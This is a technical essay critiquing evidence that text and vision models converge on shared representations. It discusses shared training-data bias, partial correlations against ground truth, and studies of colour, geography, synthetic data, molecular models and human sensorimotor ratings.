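$$\text{Cov}(\text{image similarity},\ \text{text similarity}) = \text{Var}(w) + \text{Cov}(e_{\text{img}}, e_{\text{txt}})$$

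A score such as RSA depends on the sum on the right, but only the first term reflects the truth. Shuffling the captions removes both terms, so calibrating against shuffled captions can't separate them. If the models' errors are independent, the second term is zero and agreement is good evidence. The second term can be large if both models learned from the same biased data.

Models can agree more often while their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions about which things belong together, and each is right 70 percent of the time. On some questions, both repeat the answer in a shared record, which is also right 70 percent of the time. On the rest, their errors are independent.

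| Questions answered from the common record | Models agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% |
| Half | 79% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

In the last row the second model adds nothing, although the agreement is perfect.

Christmas and snow are a real example of this. Much English text and many photographs put them together, so a text model and an image model would probably both associate them. In Sydney, though, Christmas falls in summer. The association is accurate for the places most of the records come from and wrong elsewhere, and comparing the two models wouldn't reveal this.

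Li and colleagues' argument therefore depends mainly on their premise that the world is the only common source of bias, which would make the second term zero. Without that premise, a high score doesn't show that either model has learned anything about the world beyond what people chose to record.

### When human choices are part of the answer

Information can reach the models through people without being an artifact. People made the maps and instruments behind the known latitudes of cities, but the latitude of Paris would be the same if nobody had written about Paris. To judge whether a relation is an artifact, we can ask whether it would change if people had recorded the same world differently. The link between skis and snow would remain because skis need snow, but the link between dogs and sofas could weaken a lot.

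Selection can also make a record more informative. For example, a photographer who moves closer to a bird removes a confusing background. If people record one thing more often than another, PMI partly corrects for this by dividing by how often each thing occurs. The distortion is worst when people favour certain combinations, as with the crane beside the marsh.

For some concepts, a representation ought to capture human activity. If two models both learned what a kitchen is for from human habits, they have learned something true about kitchens. Bangachev and colleagues propose that what models share is the set of attributes each object has. Their illustration includes the attribute "popular tourist attraction", which no measurement of a bridge could confirm or refute if it ignored people.

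Koepke and colleagues compare the agreement that remains in their tests to "overlapping Umwelten". The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* for the part of the world a particular creature can sense and respond to. Koepke and colleagues mean that images and text each give access to a different part of reality. One could add that both parts come from human surroundings. So a vision model trained on photographs taken by people may be a reasonable check on whether a language model has learned the world as people encounter it, but a poor check on whether people's records are accurate.

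### Three arguments against shared data

Shang and colleagues are more open than most about the problem of shared training data. They acknowledge that current models can't be completely independent, since Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. They call models "independently trained" if they differ in design, objective, training procedure and data curation, even if their data overlap. They give three reasons to think that shared data doesn't fully explain the matching steps between items.

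One argument against shared data as the cause is that the text-vision comparisons involve different modalities, so the data overlap little directly even when they come from the same web sources. This rules out the simplest kind of contamination, in which both models process the same files. It doesn't rule out overlap through alt text, or through people photographing and describing the same things.

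They also point to pairs of models with very different training data. A CLIP model trained on image-text pairs from the web and an MAE model trained on ImageNet had a step similarity of 0.38. But both are vision models, so the comparison doesn't show what text and vision models would share if their training data came from separate sources. ImageNet is also a set of photographs that people took and selected.

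Their last argument is that untrained networks score near zero. This rules out network design as the cause of the agreement, but it doesn't rule out shared data, because an untrained network hasn't processed any.

Shang and colleagues conclude that separating shared training data from shared structure in the world "remains an open question". Usama and Chang, by contrast, attribute the similarity among trained language models to shared architecture and shared data statistics, and deny that it is evidence of a common model of reality. But they didn't vary the training data, so their experiment can't establish how much the data contribute.

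### The experiment that is missing

A literature search found no study that trained a text model and a vision model on deliberately separated records and then measured their agreement. The closest is a Meta study, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which varied the text used to train language models in more than 100 controlled experiments. It found that a language model's ability to reason about images, once a vision component is attached, comes mostly from training on code, mathematics and academic text. Such text probably contains few descriptions of photographs, so captions are unlikely to be the main source of that ability. But reasoning about images is different from representing "dog" as similar to the same things as a vision model does.

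A direct test would need text with no connection to pictures, which means removing captions, alt text and the pages that host the training images. Possible sources include transcripts of conversation and books printed before photography, though those books describe an outdated world. The test would also need images that nobody framed, such as those from cameras placed at random locations and set to take pictures on a fixed schedule. Researchers could then train a text model and a vision model on ordinary data, train another of each on the separated data, and compare each text model with each vision model. If the models trained on separated data agreed as much as the ordinary ones, neither captions nor shared choices of subject would be needed to explain the agreement. If agreement fell only when the text changed, text about pictures would be the likely cause.

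Bangachev and colleagues' results suggest that less data means less agreement, so filtering would lower the agreement score even if the removed text had no special role. Each filtered set therefore needs a control of the same size, made by deleting text at random while keeping the frequencies of the test words equal in both. Filtering by keyword wouldn't be enough, because the circle of months remained even after the removal of every direct link between months.

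An approach that needs fewer resources would be to introduce a bias deliberately. Researchers could generate an artificial world with known co-occurrence probabilities, produce images and sentences from it, and leave the same combinations out of both. They could then compare each model with the true structure and with the other model. By repeating the experiment with combinations missing from only the images or only the sentences, they could measure how much a shared bias raises agreement while moving both models away from the truth.

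## Tests where the true structure is known

Researchers can test whether agreement with a vision model can replace ground truth only on subjects where the ground truth is known, such as colours, cities, and artificial datasets whose makers chose the underlying factors. There they can check whether the text models that agree with a vision model are also the accurate ones.

### Three correlations instead of one

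A test with known structure uses three lists of the distances between all pairs of items in a set, one each from the text model (T), the vision model (V) and the ground truth (G). Most cross-modal studies report only $r_{TV}$, the correlation between the two models' lists. The quantity of interest is $r_{TG}$, which measures the text model's accuracy, while $r_{VG}$ measures how good a substitute the vision model is for the ground truth.

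Any two of these correlations limit the third:

$$r_{TG} = r_{TV}\,r_{VG} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{TV}^2)(1-r_{VG}^2)}$$

The plus sign gives the highest possible value and the minus sign the lowest. Suppose the two models correlate at 0.5 and the vision model correlates with the truth at 0.8. The product is 0.40 and the square root is about 0.52, so the text model's correlation with the truth could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92.

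The formula comes from geometry. With its average subtracted, each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pair of items, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and 0.8 to about 37 degrees. If the text arrow is 60 degrees from the vision arrow, and the vision arrow is 37 degrees from the true one, then the text arrow is between 23 and 97 degrees from the true one. The same limits apply to RSA on ranks and to CKA, since both are correlations of this kind.

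Agreement between a text model and a vision model guarantees that the text model correlates positively with the truth only if $r_{TV}^2 + r_{VG}^2$ is greater than 1, where $r_{TV}$ is the correlation between the two models and $r_{VG}$ is the vision model's correlation with the truth. Distances between ImageNet classes could meet this condition, since text and vision models correlated at 0.79 on them in Koepke and colleagues' tests. If a vision model's distances correlated with the true class distances at 0.8, the text model's correlation with the true distances would be at least 0.26. For distances between individual photographs, where text and vision models correlated at 0.55, the lower limit would be −0.06.

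Where the text model falls within the range depends on how the two models' errors are related. If the errors are unrelated, the models agree only because both correlate with the truth, so $r_{TV} = r_{TG}\,r_{VG}$. In the example, the text model's accuracy would then be $0.5/0.8$, or about 0.63. This is the best case for the substitute, because a researcher who knew how accurate vision models usually are could calculate the text model's accuracy without an answer key. But shared data and human selection give reason to doubt that the errors are unrelated.

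With an answer key, one can test for independent errors by calculating a partial correlation, which measures how far the two models still agree after removing what each shares with the truth:

$$r_{TV\cdot G} = \frac{r_{TV} - r_{TG}\,r_{VG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TG}^2)(1-r_{VG}^2)}}$$

The table keeps the example's values of 0.5 and 0.8 and varies the text model's accuracy.

| Text model's correlation with the truth | Agreement left after removing the truth |
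|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | −0.84 |

In the top row, most of the models' agreement is about something other than the known structure. In the bottom row, the text model is much more accurate than its agreement with the vision model suggests, because the two models deviate from the known structure in opposite directions.

Agreement that remains after controlling for the truth need not be a shared mistake. Lisbon and San Francisco both have steep hills, trams and a red suspension bridge, and travel writers often compare them. Because of this real resemblance, a text model and a vision model might both place the cities closer together than they are on the map, and the partial correlation would count this as agreement beyond the truth. This result shows only that the models share something that coordinates don't measure. Errors in the answer key also leave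 some agreement, even if the models' own errors are independent.

### Colour words against CIELAB

Colour has a standard reference space called CIELAB, which describes each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Its scales are designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of text models against this space in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They started from a survey in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips that people had given that name. They then put the words into template sentences such as "the skirt is red", using objects that come in many colours, and averaged the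 vectors from the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

One comparison was a version of RSA that uses Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often the model and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is further apart. $\tau$ is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The other comparison used a linear map fitted from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Its score is the share of variation the map explains on held-out chips, minus the share explained when the coordinates are shuffled among the chips. For the language models, the table shows results from the best layer.

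| Source of the word vectors | RSA ($\tau$) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of nearby words | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A $\tau$ of 0.24 means that BERT answered about 62 percent of the which-is-further questions the way CIELAB does. This is better than chance, so text does contain some of the structure of colour. However, the RSA scores give little support to Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that language models encode it "markedly better" than simple word statistics. The 0.24 is the score of BERT's best layer, and its average layer scored 0.19, below fastText. Larger BERT models did match CIELAB better than smaller ones, but they only improved from 0.08, far below fastText, to about fastText's level.

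The linear map scores look much higher, but they may mostly reflect how people named the chips. Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. If 30 people called a chip "green" and 21 called it "blue", its vector contains those proportions, which are enough to roughly locate the chip among the colours. Almost any 18 distinct vectors, even random ones, could serve as the word labels. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't control for this, because it also destroys the link between the proportions and the colours. The influence of the naming data would explain why plain word counts did nearly as well as BERT.

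The match was better for warm colours like red and yellow than for cool ones like blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a finding by Gibson and colleagues that, across languages, people communicate warm colours more efficiently. Objects that matter to people tend to be warm-coloured, while cool colours are more common in backgrounds. If that is the reason, human attention influences which parts of the colour space a text model learns well. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", also matched less well.

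### Colours in pixels

Huh and colleagues added images to this comparison to illustrate their theory that models learn which things occur together. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how often each pair of colours occurred. This gave them a table of PMI between colours. They treated colours with high PMI as similar and arranged the colours in three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible.

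For text, they took 20 colour words from the same naming survey and placed them in three dimensions using distances from two language models. They did not use Abdou and colleagues' linear map because it distorts distances and easily overfits with so few items. They rotated, flipped and rescaled each arrangement to fit CIELAB, then showed the results side by side. They concluded that co-occurrence in either images or text recovers roughly the same layout as human perception.

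The pictures look alike, and the fitting probably doesn't explain the resemblance, since a rotation in three dimensions has only three adjustable angles. But Huh and colleagues reported no score, so readers have to judge the resemblance by eye. Calculating a correlation between text and images would also require another step, because the image plot shows pixel colours and the text plot shows words. The table of pixel pairs shows that photographs contain the structure of colour in a very simple form, but it isn't a vision model, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 keeps that structure.

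The study is more useful as evidence about what causes agreement. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, where shading changes gradually, so similar colours occur together. Shading doesn't explain why writers use "red" near "orange". If text and pixels still lead to the same arrangement of colours, a habit shared by photographers and caption writers is unlikely to be the cause, and no captions linked the text to the pixels.

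But CIELAB is a model of human perception. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet violet looks close to purple and pink to people, and both BERT's vectors and CIELAB place it there. A text model could learn this from writers who see colours that way. Cameras are also built for human eyes, recording red, green and blue because people have three types of colour receptor. Colour is therefore a good test of whether a text model has learned how things look to people, but a weaker test of whether it has learned physical facts that don't depend on human vision.

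### Languages that agree with each other more than with CIELAB

A newer study provides two of the three correlations, with a second language in place of the vision model. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models colour descriptions in up to ten languages. Some were plain, such as "dark green", and others were invented names, such as "garden's darkest night". Five models were text-only and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The sixth, PaliGemma2, was also trained on images.

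They used CKA to compare each layer's arrangement of colours with CIELAB, and then to compare the layer's arrangements of the same colours in two languages. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models' best scores against CIELAB were between 0.20 and 0.26, and their last layers scored between 0.08 and 0.17. The arrangements in two languages agreed much more closely with each other, scoring 0.56 to 0.71 in the embedding layer (before the network has processed the words) and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer.

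Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal, but not the geometry of colour perception. The partial correlation makes the same point. If two languages agree at 0.6 and each matches CIELAB at 0.2, the agreement left after removing CIELAB is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.2^2} \approx 0.58$$

so almost none of the agreement comes from the perceptual structure. These are round numbers chosen to resemble the published ones, not a result from the paper.

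The contrast between the two scores is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two languages in one model share the same network and often the same pieces of words, so they can agree at the embedding layer for trivial reasons. The scores are also uncalibrated, and CKA's chance level may differ between comparing two sets of high-dimensional vectors and comparing one such set with three colour coordinates. Even so, the result is a warning for cross-modal studies, because without CIELAB, a researcher could easily have taken the agreement between languages as a sign that the models had learned what colours look like.

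Descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB about four times as well as those that don't, such as "dull teal". In most of the models, the best score rose from less than 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Loyola and colleagues think basic terms evoke the standard colour categories. A simpler explanation would be that descriptions that share a colour word, such as "dark green" and "pale green", also tend to be similar colours. A model could then match CIELAB fairly well by grouping descriptions that share a colour word, without knowing that green is closer to blue than to red.

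A model can encode the information even when its geometric score is low. Simple probes could tell warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7 percent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues report that probes do best in the layers that match CIELAB most closely, but the evidence is uneven. They highlight a correlation of 0.70 for one model and dataset, but only 12.5 percent of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

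### Vision models on colour

The result for vision models also depends on which measure of human colour perception they are compared with. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reviews tests against colour spaces, similarity ratings, named categories and task performance, and argues that each measures a different aspect. It describes a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared sixteen networks with people's judgments of colour similarity, and one by Akbarinia that used an odd-one-out task with colour chips. These studies didn't use the same items as the tests of text models, so their scores can't simply be put into the formula with BERT's.

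Vision models can also be wrong about colours on which people agree strongly. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested CLIP-type models with a task based on a board game in which players match words to squares on a colour grid. For "banana", people and models both chose yellow. For "apple", people chose red, but the models chose the same blue square they chose for unrelated words such as "toad" and "axolotl".

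The repeated blue square suggests a default response, not an association between apples and blue. But a researcher who used these models as the answer key would have marked a text model wrong for associating apples with red. We can't infer from this failure how a vision-only model like DINOv2 would do, and DINOv2 couldn't play the game without additional training because it hasn't learned to connect words to colours.

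### Coordinates of places

The strongest evidence about text models and geography is Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can predict the coordinates of cities from Llama-2's activations, although fixed word vectors contain much of the same information. One literature search found no study that compared a text model with a model of satellite or street images and scored both against the true coordinates, though one may exist.

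The vision side has only recently been tested carefully. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) tests whether latitude and longitude can be recovered from three sets of vectors, AlphaEarth and two versions of Tessera, all made from satellite data without coordinates as input. Every site is a solar farm, which keeps the type of surface constant, so a probe can't succeed just by distinguishing deserts from forests. The study evaluates the probes on regions they were not fitted on and compares them with a baseline that uses only the sites' appearance.

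A three-way test would need similar precautions. A vision model could estimate the latitude of cities well from vegetation and the angle of shadows, while a text model could do so from the languages and countries mentioned near each city's name. They might agree on latitude because both had learned something about climate. Testing them within a single country would make it harder for either to succeed by recognising climate zones or national building styles.

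Captions are a poor way to connect the two models for this purpose. *What Words Keep of a Place* (2026) compared text descriptions of street views with descriptions of satellite images of the same places. Matching descriptions had an average similarity of 0.87, but descriptions of different places were often at least as similar. The word "building" appeared in over 90 percent of the descriptions of both kinds. A text model given only such descriptions would have little chance of locating the places, however much geography it had learned. A fairer test would give the text model city names and the vision model many images of each city.

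### Worlds with known factors

In an artificial dataset, researchers can decide what each kind of input contains. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, used such datasets to test when separately trained networks agree and whether their agreement predicts good performance.

They built each example from three groups of numbers: a shared group $x_r$ and two private groups, $x_{u1}$ and $x_{u2}$. The two inputs were

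$$x_1 = [x_r,\, x_{u1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi([x_r,\, x_{u2}])$$

where $\phi$ is a reversible scrambling that makes the second input look different without removing any information. They then calculated a label from a fixed number of these values. In some datasets the label depended only on shared values, and in others it depended increasingly on private ones. One network learned to predict the label from $x_1$ and another from $x_2$, and Tjandrasuwita and colleagues compared the two networks using CKA with a built-in correction for chance.

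The highest agreement that any pair of networks reached fell as the label depended more on private values, with a rank correlation between −0.83 and −1.00 depending on how heavily the second input was scrambled. The inputs always contained the same shared group, so the fall came from what the networks had to learn. Two models can therefore have the same information available and still disagree because their training rewards different parts of it.

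Larger networks agreed more when the label depended mainly on shared values, especially if the network had more layers than the scrambling. When the label depended mostly on private values, extra layers improved the predictions but increased agreement only a little. At high levels of private information, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was close to zero on average and sometimes negative.

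Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also used the Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 study and had GPT-4 rewrite the captions at ten levels, adding more and more information that the image didn't contain. As the level rose, the highest agreement between language models and DINOv2 fell almost steadily, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But the rewriting also removed what the captions had said about the picture, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of added text from that of lost description.

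For real recordings, *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* reports that how closely agreement tracks accuracy depends on the task. With pictures of digits and recordings of people speaking the same digits, where either input is enough to identify the digit, agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.94 for the vision networks and 0.97 for the audio ones. On four video datasets about emotion, humour and sarcasm, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Sarcasm may depend on the speaker's tone, which a transcript lacks, or on the wording, which the face doesn't show.

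These experiments support using agreement as a substitute for ground truth when both inputs contain everything that matters, as with digits. "Dog" may be close to this case, but "kitchen" is further from it, because much of what people do in kitchens appears in text but not in photographs. The artificial networks were small and learned from labels, unlike DINOv2 or a language model, so the levels at which agreement stopped predicting accuracy don't apply to those models. The networks were also scored on how well they predicted the label. Because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues chose the underlying factors, they could have compared each network's arrangement of the examples with the true one, but they didn't report that comparison.

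### Models of matter that fail in the same way

Scientific models allow agreement to be compared with a calculated truth on a large scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive the 3D positions of atoms, some receive molecules written as strings of characters, and a few are ordinary language models. For many structures, quantum-mechanical calculations give the energy, so researchers can measure the error in a model's prediction.

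On materials similar to those in the training data, the results fit the Platonic hypothesis well. The models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model, while the weak models differed from one another. Models that read strings agreed with models that receive atomic positions, and their CKNNA scores were higher than any found between language and vision models. These two inputs contain unusually similar information, because a small molecule's string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and this largely determines the molecule's shape.

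Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the models on molecules very different from the materials most of them had learned from. Nearly all performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations grouped by network design, whereas on familiar materials they had grouped by training data. Similar networks apparently process unfamiliar input in similar ways, and the resulting representations leave out features that matter for the molecules' energy.

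These models agreed without being accurate, and they did so on the kind of input for which people most need a substitute for ground truth. That need is mostly for rare or new things, and two models could agree on those because neither has learned much about them. A shared network design is less likely to produce agreement between text and vision models, which receive different inputs, than between two models that receive the same atoms. But text and vision models might both fall back on a rough category, for example by treating an unfamiliar animal as a generic mammal.

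Agreement on nearest neighbours was higher for the familiar materials than for the unfamiliar molecules, but agreement over all distances was higher for the molecules. Someone relying on agreement over all distances would have trusted the models most where they were failing, whereas the neighbour score would have given some warning. This evidence comes from one pair of datasets, but it is a reason to prefer neighbour scores that doesn't depend on chance or the number of dimensions.

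MACE-OFF showed the reverse pattern. Trained on small molecules, it predicted their energies accurately but agreed only weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues see the weak agreement as a sign that it had found a narrow solution, and another model, Orb V3, did outperform it on a broader benchmark. Still, a researcher who judged MACE-OFF by agreement alone would have rejected a model that was accurate on the small molecules tested.

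### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

For many concepts, the closest thing to ground truth is a large set of human ratings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses thousands of people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered general qualities, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to imagine, and bodily ones, such as how much people experience it by smell or through movements of the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words, given the same instructions.

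The models matched people well on most general qualities, with correlations above 0.5, and less well on bodily qualities. Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model differed from an individual person more than two people differ from each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, they found no evidence that it did. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

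In comparisons of the whole arrangement of words, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on general qualities, but much less well on movement. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement. The weakness in bodily qualities is therefore fairly consistent, but movement is the hardest for only some models.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, rated qualities related to vision more like people did than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. They were also newer and differed in other ways, so images may not be the only reason. The ratings came from prompts and may not reflect how a model's internal vectors are arranged.

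If text leaves out how things feel and what people do with them, a vision model can supply only part of what is missing. Photographs show a rose's colour and shape, but not its smell or the care needed to pick it up by the stem. A text model and a vision model could agree perfectly in placing "rose" next to "tulip", even if neither had learned that roses have a much stronger scent than tulips and, unlike tulips, have thorns that hurt.
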